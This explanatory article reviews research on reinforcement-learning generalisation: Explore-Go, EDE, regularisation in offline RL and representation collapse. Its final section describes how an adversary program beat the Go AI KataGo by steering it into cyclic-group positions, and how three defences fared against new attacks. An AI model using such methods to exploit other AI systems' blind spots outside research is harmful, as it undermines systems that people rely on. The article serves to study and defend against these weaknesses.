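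The task is a cross-shaped grid with four arms, each two cells long. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the centre, which ends the episode. Training uses four versions of the task, called contexts, and the context stays the same throughout an episode. Each context has a different background colour (blue, green, red or magenta) and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. From the end of an arm, the agent can also step directly to the end of the next one. Without these moves, it could never see another arm during an episode, because entering the centre ends it.

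On the optimal paths, the background colour determines the right move. With a blue background, the agent starts at the top and moves down twice, and each of the other colours goes with one of the other directions. A settled agent's data therefore contain only eight states, two for each colour. A network can choose correctly in all eight from the colour alone, without using the agent's position.

The agent could reach all eight cells outside the centre in each of the four contexts, which makes 32 states. For each colour, two of the eight cells require a move down, two up, two left and two right, so the colour now predicts the correct move no better than chance. If the states are equally common, the normalised mutual information between colour and correct move falls from 1 for the original eight states to 0 for all 32.

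Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO agents on the four contexts. They then tested them with a white background, which no action could have produced during training. Over 100 runs, ordinary PPO solved the training contexts almost perfectly but did not reliably reach the centre with the white background. Agents that began each episode with up to eight random moves learned more slowly and reached a similar training score, but did significantly better with the white background.

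### Why irrelevant states can help

An agent that starts at the top with a blue background never needs to know what to do in the right-hand arm. Learning it anyway helps if a later test starts there, because the agent has already practised that situation. The white background is a harder case because the agent cannot practise it.

Here the extra states help by changing which rule fits the data. "Top arm, green" requires the same move as "top arm, blue", so training on both encourages the network to ignore the colour. Researchers who train image classifiers often get this effect through data augmentation, in which they add altered copies of each picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured, with the same label. They have to know in advance which alterations preserve the label, but an exploring agent doesn't, because the environment already contains the altered copies.

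More exploration doesn't guarantee success on white. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same task, acknowledges that a network could learn to ignore the difference between the four training colours and still respond strangely to a fifth. The comparison with data augmentation also depends on correct labels, because a network trained on an altered copy with the wrong label learns that the alteration matters.

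### Random transitions in a DQN buffer

Four Rooms is a larger grid maze from Minigrid, a collection of simple navigation tasks. Walls with single-cell doorways divide it into four rooms, and the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 100 steps. Weltevrede and colleagues trained on 200 contexts that differed in the doorways, the goal, and the agent's starting position and direction. The main test used 200 new arrangements of the doorways, so the agent could not reach the test states from any training context.

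In one experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random transitions to the replay buffer of a DQN agent. Each transition records what one action does in one state, so the additions widened the buffer's coverage without changing how the agent played. The score in the training mazes hardly changed, and the score in new mazes rose slightly. But the network's value estimates became less accurate, as measured by the average error between the estimated and true optimal values over every reachable state of the training mazes.

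The cross-shaped task can illustrate how this happens. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving down from the end of the top arm is worth 0.9, because the next move earns 1. Suppose the buffer contains this first move on a green background but no moves from the next cell. If DQN estimates that cell's value as 0.4, the target for the first move is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. On a blue background, where the agent has practised the whole path, the target for the same move is 0.9. The network can fit both targets only by using the background colour.

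The added transition was supposed to show the agent that colour doesn't matter, but its faulty target has created a new false correlation with colour. In the Four Rooms experiment, the benefit of seeing more states slightly outweighed this harm. Weltevrede and colleagues wanted the wider coverage without the bad targets.

### The Explore-Go procedure

Their method, Explore-Go, changes only how the agent collects its experience:

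1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a number k at random between 0 and a fixed maximum K.
2. For the first k steps, an exploration policy that ignores the task's reward controls the agent.
3. The main agent then takes over and tries to solve the task from wherever it is. If it has a memory, the algorithm clears it, as if the episode had just begun.
4. The main agent trains only on the steps after the takeover. The exploration steps can be used to train the exploration policy.
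5. When the episode ends, the environment resets to one of its usual starts and the algorithm draws a new k.

Random actions were enough to explore the cross. In Four Rooms, the exploration policy learned from a novelty bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent had taken that action in that state across all episodes. The agent received the bonus only the first time it took the action in that state in each episode. The bonus was therefore at most 0.5 for the fourth use and at most 0.1 for the hundredth, which pushed the policy towards unfamiliar parts of the maze.

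PPO can't simply train on another policy's actions, because its updates are designed for actions chosen by the current policy. Explore-Go meets this requirement because PPO chooses every action after the takeover. The method widens the data by varying where PPO starts, so it works with both on-policy and off-policy algorithms. The random openings in *Amidar* also varied the starting point, using a fixed number of random actions. Unlike Self-Trajectory Augmentation, Explore-Go doesn't need a simulator that can restore a stored state.

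DQN could validly train on the exploration steps too, but when Weltevrede and colleagues added them to the buffer, the value error rose and the score in new mazes fell. Adding random transitions to ordinary DQN had also raised the error, but it had improved the score. The results probably differ because ordinary DQN had little coverage to begin with, while Explore-Go already had plenty, so the added steps contributed only bad targets.

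The choice of K made little difference within a broad range. A very small K produces few new starting states, and a very large one uses up most of the episode before the main agent can learn anything.

### Results in mazes, *Doom* and robot control

Weltevrede and colleagues combined the method with five algorithms. The *Doom* task comes from ViZDoom, a research platform built on the first-person shooter. The agent has to find a piece of armour and sees only what is in front of it. Finger Turn and Reacher come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks. In both, the agent moves part of a robot's body to a target position. APPO is a version of PPO that collects data and learns in parallel, and RAD is SAC trained on randomly cropped images.

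| Task | Algorithm | Training contexts | K | Effect in new contexts |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Four Rooms | PPO | 200 | 50 | Clear improvement |
| Four Rooms | DQN | 200 | 50 | Clear improvement |
| Four Rooms, smaller maze | SAC | 40 | 60 | Clear improvement |
| *Doom* | APPO | 4 armour positions | 200 | Clear improvement |
| Finger Turn and Reacher, from joint positions | SAC | 5 | 200 | Slight, possibly due to chance |
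| Finger Turn, from images | RAD | 30 | 200 | Clear improvement |
| Reacher, from images | RAD | 30 | 200 | Less certain |

The SAC result in Four Rooms comes from an earlier version of the paper. That version also reported a clearer benefit for SAC on Finger Turn and Reacher, based on ten runs. With 30 runs, the benefit shrank, and Weltevrede and colleagues called its significance questionable. In two other robot tasks, running and walking, SAC did about as well in new contexts as in training, so there was no performance drop for exploration to reduce.

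Explore-Go helps in Four Rooms, but the agent still does worse in new mazes than in the ones it trained on. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025), the PPO agent trained with Explore-Go scored 0.92 in the training mazes and 0.74 in new ones.

The first Explore-Go paper had tested the method on Procgen, with less success. Its PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each of the 16 games. Scores on new levels showed no clear difference in 11 games, seemed better in *Bigfish*, *Plunder* and *Starpilot*, and seemed slightly worse in *Chaser* and *Ninja*. With only five runs per game, some of these differences may be noise.

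In the three games that seemed to improve, other objects move on their own, so the scene changes even if the agent barely moves. The enemies in *Amidar* also move on their own. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploration policy was not very good at finding new situations in the other games. It learned from random network distillation, a novelty bonus that is large when one network poorly predicts the output of a second, fixed network. Such bonuses were mostly developed for single environments, and several studies have found that they can work poorly when every episode has a new layout.

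### Exploring throughout training instead

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) had already argued that an agent should keep exploring after it has solved its training tasks. Its simplest example is a five-by-five grid. The agent trains from one corner, four moves from the goal, and is tested from another corner, eight moves away. It stores its action values in a lookup table, so the example involves no representation learning.

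Over 1,000 episodes, they compared an ε-greedy agent with one that picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c√(log t / N(s, a))

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the action in that state, and c sets the strength of the bonus. After 1,000 steps, the bonus is about 2.6c for an action tried once and 0.26c for one tried 100 times. Both agents quickly became optimal from the usual start. From the new corner, the agent with the bonus found the best route almost every time over 100 runs, while the ε-greedy agent did much worse and its results varied widely.

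For image-based games, Jiang and colleagues built Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE). It trains several output layers on top of shared features, and each predicts a range of possible returns instead of an average. When their predictions for an action differ, the agent is uncertain because it lacks experience of that action, and EDE adds a bonus for trying it. When they all predict the same wide range of returns, more experience won't reduce the uncertainty. This second kind of uncertainty is common in Procgen because the same scene can occur in levels of different lengths. Agents that explored in response to both kinds did significantly worse than agents that explored only in response to the first.

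EDE also runs many copies of the agent in parallel and gives each a different, fixed exploration strength. Jiang and colleagues call this temporally equalised exploration (TEE). They introduced it because a network may lose what it has learned about places that a good policy no longer visits.

On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the version of DQN it builds on. The novelty bonus and TEE both contributed, the bonus more than TEE. In Crafter, a survival game with a new world in every episode, adding EDE raised the score of another DQN variant from 4.3% to 11.7%. But Crafter's supply of training worlds is almost unlimited, so the improvement shows faster learning, not better performance outside the training data. Some of the Procgen gain may also come from faster learning, since an agent that learns its training levels better will usually do better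 on new ones too.

Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with their own version of TEE in Four Rooms. They gave 50 copies of a DQN agent different weights on the novelty bonus, from 0.45 down to about 0.03. Explore-Go did significantly better in new mazes and had lower value error.

The earlier version of the paper contains a more puzzling comparison between Explore-Go and TEE. In that version, ten copies of the TEE agent used different rates of random actions, and nine of them acted at random at least 80% of the time. This agent visited more of the mazes than Explore-Go, kept more varied data in its buffer and chose the best action in a larger share of the reachable states. It still scored lower than Explore-Go, even in test mazes that had the same doorways and goals as the training mazes and differed only in where the agent started.

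An agent can know the best action in more states yet reach the goal less often, possibly because its mistakes are in states that more routes cross. If a policy is right in 95% of states and its errors are spread evenly, it makes ten correct choices in a row only about 60% of the time. A policy with more errors can do better if most of them are in corners that few routes cross. Explore-Go has the main agent practise complete routes from each new start, which should remove errors along those routes first.

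Neither paper compares the two methods on Procgen. EDE has the stronger results there, but it builds on a value-based algorithm, whereas the Explore-Go experiments used PPO.

### Do accurate targets make the difference?

In an earlier version of their paper, Weltevrede and colleagues attributed the benefit to the number of tasks the agent can solve from start to finish, but in the final version they emphasise wide coverage combined with accurate values. The experiments fit both explanations. Explore-Go changes the starting states, the routes the agent practises and the accuracy of its targets together, so we can't tell from a comparison with DQN or TEE how much each contributes. A cleaner test would keep the states the same and change only the targets.

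The 2025 paper on ensembles comes close to such a test, although it had another purpose. Weltevrede and colleagues trained a new network to copy a finished agent, the teacher, a process called policy distillation. The teacher was the PPO agent trained with Explore-Go. They took half of the training data from the teacher's episodes and half from those of a pure exploration policy, and used the data in two ways. In distillation, the new network learned the action probabilities that the teacher would give in every state, including those only the explorer had visited. In behavioural cloning, it learned the actions in the data, so half of its examples came from a policy that never solves the task.

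The mixed data led to significantly better scores in new mazes than the teacher's episodes alone when the teacher labelled the explorer's states, but to considerably worse scores when the labels were the explorer's own actions. This supports the idea behind Explore-Go, but the explorer's actions are much worse labels than DQN's slightly inaccurate targets. The teacher had also trained from varied starts. An ordinary PPO agent might choose poor actions in the explorer's states, and a network that copied it would learn those actions too.

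The paper also proves a result about how coverage affects new contexts. It assumes that the contexts are related by a symmetry, such as rotation, that leaves the best action unchanged, and that the teacher is optimal in the training contexts. If N copies of the network train separately and the agent uses their average output, then with high probability

loss in new contexts ≤ M · (κ · C₁ + C₂ / √N)

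M, C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the task and the network. κ measures how far the most unusual new context is from the nearest one in the training data, so it shrinks as coverage grows. The proof requires infinitely wide networks and an environment that changes smoothly. The bound may be too loose to be informative about a real agent.

A more practical check uses a simulated robot arm that has to bring its hand to a target. The arm's shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the target. For rotations, κ is 2 sin(δ/2), where δ is the largest angle between a new shoulder position and the nearest one in training.

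| Shoulder positions in training | δ | κ | Score in training | Score at new positions |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 90° | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 45° | 0.77 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 22.5° | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

The training scores are nearly identical, so they don't reveal the large differences at new positions. With four positions in training, averaging 100 networks instead of using one raised the score at new positions from 0.78 to 0.98.

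An exploring agent cannot add contexts, and each new shoulder position is a new context. A further experiment therefore kept four positions and varied only the arm's starting pose, which the agent could change by moving. Training on one pose per position gave a score of 0.39 in new contexts. Adding the poses from the other three positions, so that every pose appeared at every position, raised the score to 0.48. Adding the same number of randomly chosen poses instead gave 0.49. The extra states evidently didn't have to be exact altered copies of the old ones, so the comparison with data augmentation can be a loose one. All of these networks learned from a teacher trained on the full range of contexts, so their labels were good throughout.

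None of these studies examined what the networks' features contain. The white background comes closest to testing the representation, because only the colour is new. In Four Rooms, a network's features might retain all the necessary information and its outputs might still be wrong for an unfamiliar layout.

### The cost of exploring first

With K set to 50, the agent explores for about 25 steps of each episode, and the main agent learns nothing from them. In Procgen the average was about 100 steps. Weltevrede and colleagues give these unused steps as one reason Explore-Go slowed learning in several games without improving the final result.

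Distillation can reduce the number of steps spent exploring by leaving exploration until after training. In the Four Rooms experiment, collecting a varied dataset with the finished teacher took about 12% as many steps as training the teacher. Averaging ten networks distilled from that dataset produced a policy that did significantly better in new mazes than the teacher.

Most of the successful tests are also tasks in which the agent has to reach a place or a position, and can still do so after wandering for a while. In other tasks, exploration could use up a limited supply of fuel or leave a walking robot on the ground, and the main agent would then practise from starting states from which no policy could succeed. Self-Trajectory Augmentation avoids this by discarding states with low scores, but Explore-Go has no such filter. On a physical machine, the exploration itself could cause damage,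 and it would be repeated in every training episode.

Key2Door, where adding noise to the actions wasn't enough, would be a useful next test. An agent that moves entirely at random lacks the key on about one in six of its visits to the last location. If the main agent took over there without the key, it would have to learn to turn back for it, and such starts would not become rarer as the agent improved.

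## Offline datasets with low coverage: what regularisation adds

Explore-Go widens an agent's data by letting it explore, but an offline agent must learn from a fixed dataset. Most of these datasets come from controllers that were performing a task rather than exploring. This makes the datasets smaller and less varied than many methods need, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Researchers who can't collect more data often use regularisation, which adds a term to the training loss that favours some solutions over others.

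### Two variables that always agree

Suppose the office robot's network chooses between copies (+1) and coffee (−1) by calculating

f = w₁ · location + w₂ · order

Location is +1 in the printer room and −1 in the corridor. Order is +1 for copies and −1 for coffee, so the right answer always equals the order. In the settled robot's data the two variables are always equal, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, and only the penalty distinguishes between these solutions.

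The penalty |w₁| + |w₂| favours using few variables. Suppose the location signal is twice as strong, at +2 and −2, so that the weights must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. Using only the location then gives a penalty of 0.5, and using only the order gives a penalty of 1, so training settles on the location. Given a coffee order in the printer room, the network outputs +1 and the robot brings copies. If the order had been the stronger signal, training would have settled on the order instead, because the choice depends on the scale of the inputs and not on which variable matters.

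Weight decay, which penalises w₁² + w₂², spreads the weight instead. With equally strong signals it gives w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, so the network keeps both variables. But for a coffee order in the printer room, the output is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which favours neither choice. One training example of that situation would determine the weights, because it requires w₁ − w₂ = −1. Combined with w₁ + w₂ = 1, this gives w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1.

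Deep networks may not keep both variables even with weight decay. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small network trained to separate two classes of points ignored their vertical position when the horizontal position was enough to separate them. Weight decay, longer training and dropout (switching off random units during training) made no difference. This happens because an example contributes less to training once the network classifies it correctly. With the usual classification loss, its contribution is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If the location has already raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, the training signal for using the order has fallen to a fiftieth of what it was.

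*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), which includes the experiment with joined digits and photographs, reports that changing the kind of regularisation did not stop the networks from relying on the simplest feature. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that networks store many copies of a simple feature. If nine features encode the location and one encodes the order, weight decay gives each a weight of 0.1, so the location has a total weight of 0.9 and the order only 0.1. The paper proposes a penalty to reduce this over-reliance.

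Researchers use penalties to stop features from collapsing, to keep an agent away from actions missing from its data, and to keep information that the data make redundant. Experiments with agents support the first two uses, but the work on the third mostly concerns classifiers.

### Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from a dataset without rewards and receive their task afterwards. The agent approximates the new reward as r(s) ≈ φ(s)·z, where φ(s) are the learned features and z is a list of weights. It then follows a policy trained for that z. As in a value network, states with identical features are indistinguishable, so the features limit which tasks the agent can do.

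Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction (RLDP) learns features that predict later features. The network encodes a starting state as h₀ = φ(s₀), then uses the recorded actions to predict h₁, h₂ and so on. The prediction loss is

L_d = average of Σ ‖hₜ − φ̄(sₜ)‖²

where φ̄ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The sum covers one or five steps, depending on the experiment. Because the loss uses only recorded actions, it avoids the extrapolation errors that come from bootstrapping on untried ones.

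The loss also has a useless solution, in which the network gives every state features of zero and so predicts perfectly. A standard precaution is to use a slowly updated copy of the network as the target. Jajoo and colleagues found that this prevented complete collapse, but the features of different states still became more alike during training. Their data came from an exploring agent, so features can partly collapse even when the data are varied.

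RLDP therefore adds an orthogonality term. It scales every feature vector to a squared length of d, the number of features, and computes

L_r = ‖Σ − I‖², where Σ = average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ

Each entry of the matrix Σ is the average product of two features. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If there are two features and every state has the values (1, 1), both off-diagonal entries of Σ are 1 and L_r = 2. If half the states have (1, 1) and half have (1, −1), the products of the two features average to 0 and L_r = 0.

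The total loss is L_d + λL_r, where L_d is the prediction loss and L_r is the orthogonality term. Even λ = 0.01 stopped the features from growing more alike, and λ = 1 gave the best returns. In a task where a point moves around a plane, training on prediction alone gave different places similar features. With the orthogonality term added, a two-dimensional map of the features showed much more of the plane's layout.

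The term rewards any difference between the states in the dataset, whether or not it matters for the task. In the office, the representation could use (1, 1) for the corridor and (1, −1) for the printer room, regardless of the order. L_r would then be zero, and the prediction loss could be zero too, because the robot's next location depends only on its current location and its action. In varied data, each location would occur with both orders, so the pressure for more independent features might lead the representation to encode the order. In the settled robot's data, the order adds no new distinction between states in the printer room.

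Jajoo and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the one-step version:

loss of return ≤ D · R/(1 − γ)² · √[L / (1 − √(L/λ))] + ε/(1 − γ)

L is the total training loss, which must be below λ. R is the largest reward and ε is the error in choosing the highest-valued action. D compares how often the best policy and the learned policy visit state-action pairs with how common those pairs are in the data. The guarantee doesn't apply if either policy visits a pair that the data lack. It is also loose. With D, R and λ all equal to 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0, a training loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall in return of about 1,050, although no return can exceed 100.

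### RLDP on narrow datasets

The main low-coverage test used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Its "medium" datasets each hold a million steps from a partly trained SAC agent controlling a simulated robot. The "medium-expert" datasets combine equal amounts of expert and weaker data. On the scale below, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Each score is an average over ten runs.

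| Dataset | FB | PSM | HILP | RLDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 39.3 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 49.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 52.2 | 49.9 | 68.5 | 86.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 43.8 | 33.5 | 52.2 | 44.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 54.6 | 14.6 | 68.2 | 77.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 43.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 83.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 60.2 | 79.3 | 93.7 | 103.9 |

Forward-backward representations (FB) and PSM learn features by predicting which states various policies would visit. HILP learns features in which the distance between two states reflects how hard it is to get from one to the other. All three methods use bootstrapping.

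RLDP had the highest average on five of the six datasets, and its lead over HILP was statistically significant on three. Jajoo and colleagues also report a significant lead over FB on all six, but that can't be right for Hopper medium, where the averages differ by about one point and the standard deviations are 13.1 and 6.7.

A further experiment tested different combinations of losses for learning features on the medium-expert datasets, with four runs each. The Bellman loss is the bootstrapped loss that FB uses.

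| Losses used to learn the features | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Orthogonality | 51.4 | 56.1 | 95.1 |
| Prediction | 49.0 | 54.6 | 97.5 |
| Bellman | 64.4 | 59.0 | 89.1 |
| Bellman + orthogonality (FB) | 55.5 | 49.9 | 36.9 |
| Prediction + orthogonality (RLDP) | 88.6 | 75.5 | 101.3 |
| All three | 89.5 | 49.3 | 27.1 |

Adding an orthogonality penalty to the prediction loss raised the score by 40 points on HalfCheetah and 21 on Hopper, but made little difference on Walker2d. Adding it to the Bellman loss lowered the average score on all three robots, so the penalty's benefit depends on which loss it is added to. Adding the Bellman loss to RLDP did no harm on HalfCheetah but greatly lowered the score on Walker2d.

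Orthogonality alone scored 95.1 on Walker2d, although it involves no learning about what actions do. One likely reason is that every method in these D4RL tests also had a term that kept its policy close to the dataset's actions, and half of the Walker2d dataset came from an expert. The term makes the comparison between features fairer, but it also gave the policies less reason to leave familiar states. Jajoo and colleagues scored the policies on ordinary returns, so the results don't show how well they would perform in rarely visited states.

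### Proximal Feature Optimization

Features can also collapse while an agent is collecting its own data. Moalla and colleagues measured falling feature ranks in PPO and found that the drop undermines the algorithm's clipping rule, because an update for one state also changes the action probabilities in others with similar features.

Suppose only one feature still varies, with a value of 1 in state x and 3 in state y, and two actions start with equal probability in both states. With a clipping limit of 10%, PPO stops raising the favoured action's probability in x when it reaches 0.55. By then, the same updates have raised that action's probability in y to about 0.65, 29% above its starting value.

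Proximal Feature Optimization (PFO) limits changes in the features directly. It adds the penalty

L_PFO = average of ‖φ_new(s) − φ_old(s)‖²

over the states in the batch, where φ_old comes from the network that collected the batch. Moalla and colleagues apply it to the features before the activation function. This lets the penalty act on dead neurons, which output zero for every state and so receive no training signal through their outputs.

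The experiments used more training passes over each batch to bring on the collapse sooner. Performance collapsed in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks. In the Atari games, nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer died, and the agent chose actions almost at random in every state. This collapse was far more severe than the failure in the Frozen T-Maze, where the agent still performed well on its usual paths.

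With PFO, the feature rank was higher, fewer neurons died and the policy stayed closer to the clipping limits. Performance no longer collapsed in *Phoenix* and *NameThisGame*, the two Atari games where the problem had been worst, and the best runs improved slightly. Each comparison covered 15 runs. Sharing layers between the policy and value networks also helped in these games, but in *Gravitar*, where rewards are rare, it made the collapse worse.

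None of these tests started the agent in rarely visited states, since the returns came from training episodes. PFO constrains features only for states in the current batch, and only relative to the previous round. If the network has already merged two states, the penalty discourages separating them. The penalty might still slow the loss of a variable that the network used earlier in training. The signal-swap test in the Frozen T-Maze could show whether it does.

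### Avoiding untried actions

Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, tested a penalty with a different purpose. FB tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from its data, especially when the dataset is small. Their version adds a term proportional to

average Q(s, a) for actions the estimates favour − average Q(s, a) for actions in the data

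Reducing this difference lowers the value of attractive but untried actions. A further entropy term spreads the penalty over several such actions.

In one demonstration, every leftward action was removed from a maze dataset, which still contained enough information to reach two goals. FB overvalued the missing actions and reached neither goal, while the penalised version reached both. On D4RL, where the agents had no term keeping them close to the dataset's actions, FB's score was only 10% of that of an offline method trained for the specific task. The penalty raised this to about 68%.

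For the office robot, the penalty would discourage an untested turn through a side door, but it wouldn't help with a coffee order in the printer room. If the features omit the order, the penalty favours the familiar action there, which is to fetch copies.

Uneven coverage creates a further problem, because a method that lowers the values of untried actions will lower different ones in different places. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) studied this with the simulated arm whose shoulder can be anywhere on a circle, in *Generalization in offline RL*. They trained networks to predict action values that were deliberately too low. When the errors were the same at all four training positions, the score at new positions was 0.99, even with errors ten times the largest possible return. When the errors differed between positions, errors the size of the largest possible return reduced that score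 to 0.68, although the training score was still perfect.

### Telling the network what to ignore

The same study shows how a penalty can solve the problem of two variables that always agree. Weltevrede and colleagues trained an offline algorithm on data from one shoulder position and tested it at others. They knew that rotating the whole scene leaves the best action unchanged, so they could either add rotated copies to the training data or penalise the network for responding differently to a scene and its rotated copy. The table gives average test scores over 20 runs.

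| Quality of the original data | No rotations | Rotated copies as data | Penalty on different outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The penalty's advantage over adding rotated copies was clearest on the weaker datasets. Adding a rotated copy of a poor example still trains the agent to take a poor action, whereas the penalty only trains it to give the same output for the original and the rotated version. Applying the penalty to the last hidden layer instead of the output worked no better than adding the copies, probably because the final layer could still respond to the rotation.

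In the office example, the equivalent penalty would compare outputs for the same order in different locations. It is zero only when w₁ = 0, which leaves w₂ = 1, the correct solution. But, as with data augmentation, the designer has to know that the location is irrelevant to the choice, so the penalty doesn't help when nobody has noticed the correlation. A designer who wrongly believed that the order was irrelevant could use the same method to remove its influence, and the resulting solution would fit the settled robot's data just as well.

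### Penalties compared with more data

The rotated copies in that experiment contain no new experience, but Jeen and colleagues compared results using data that do. They trained FB with and without their penalty on either 100,000 steps or the full datasets from simulated robots and mazes, and summarised the scores across 17 tasks.

| Training data | FB | FB with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| All datasets, 100,000 steps each | 99 | 148 |
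| All datasets, full size | 256 | 267 |
| Random behaviour, full size | 111 | 131 |
| Novelty-seeking behaviour, full size | 389 | 390 |

On the small datasets, the penalty raised the score by 49 points, while using the full datasets without the penalty raised it by 157. Replacing data from random behaviour with data from novelty-seeking behaviour helped even more, adding 278 points and leaving almost nothing for the penalty to correct. These tests measured ordinary task performance, so a similar test in rarely visited states could give different results.

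For world models, Chen and colleagues tested adding data but not adding a penalty. One of their controls still suggests a limit on what a better representation could achieve. When a tandem agent used the same world model as the active agent at every training step, its performance almost recovered in one hopping task but remained much worse in a task with a four-legged robot. Improving the model alone would not have been enough in the four-legged task, because the agent's policy had also gone wrong.

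## Go programs and language models: evidence from larger systems

Most of the agents in the earlier experiments were small and were trained for a single study. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, has trained on more than 100 million games since 2020 and plays far better than any person. Researchers have still beaten it repeatedly by leading it into positions that rarely occur in its own games. Language models trained with reinforcement learning narrow in a different way, giving a smaller range of answers.

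### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves much as MuZero does, but its search uses the real rules of Go. The network learns to imitate the search and to predict who will win, and the improved network plays the next games.

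Because the same program plays both sides, the data contain mainly the positions that strong players reach against each other. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that cyclic groups, whose stones form a closed loop, are very uncommon in normal play. One likely reason is that a large loop needs an opponent who spends many moves on stones that seem lost, and a copy of KataGo would rarely do that. Self-play could still reach these positions, since every move that leads to them is legal.

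### Beating KataGo with a weak player

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position and used it to predict KataGo's replies. Their first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. After they blocked this strategy with a simple rule, a new adversary learned to attack cyclic groups.

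In a typical game, the adversary places a small group that looks dead, KataGo surrounds it with a loop of stones, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the loop. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the loop until move 189. A player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In these games, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

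The table shows how often the adversary won. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so more visits mean a longer search before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move, even on high-end home computers.

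The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server. The team's expert learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The strategy therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves. The unmodified adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

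### What happens inside the network

Wang and colleagues also examined KataGo's network using pairs of boards that differed by a stone or two. One board had a closed loop and the other a broken one, but the best move and the fate of every group were the same on both. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently. At layer 26 of roughly 40, a few channels (the separate maps of the board that each layer computes) responded strongly to the difference but barely responded to a similar change on a board where the loop was already broken.

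The network therefore detects whether a loop is closed. Its error is more like the one in *Amidar*, where filling in a single segment completely changed the agent's behaviour, than the one in the Frozen T-Maze, where the agent ignored the signal. KataGo also receives liberty counts in its input, so it doesn't have to work them out from the stones.

The comparison doesn't show what the channels represent or whether they cause the mistake. Versions of KataGo with and without training on cyclic positions begin to differ several layers earlier, so layer 26 may only pass on an error from an earlier layer.

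### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions taken from the attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 400 test games against a version using search. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

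In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.

The other defence replaced the network's architecture. KataGo's convolutional layers combine information from neighbouring points, so information about distant stones has to pass through many layers. A vision transformer can relate any two parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one entirely on its own games until it reached roughly the level of top human players.

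The table shows the results of new attacks on all three defences. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI.

| Defence | Visits per move | New attack | Attack's win rate |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Cyclic | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 27% |
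| Added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Cyclic | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | Cyclic, separately trained | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | Cyclic, from the final round | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Cyclic | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But it used less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent.

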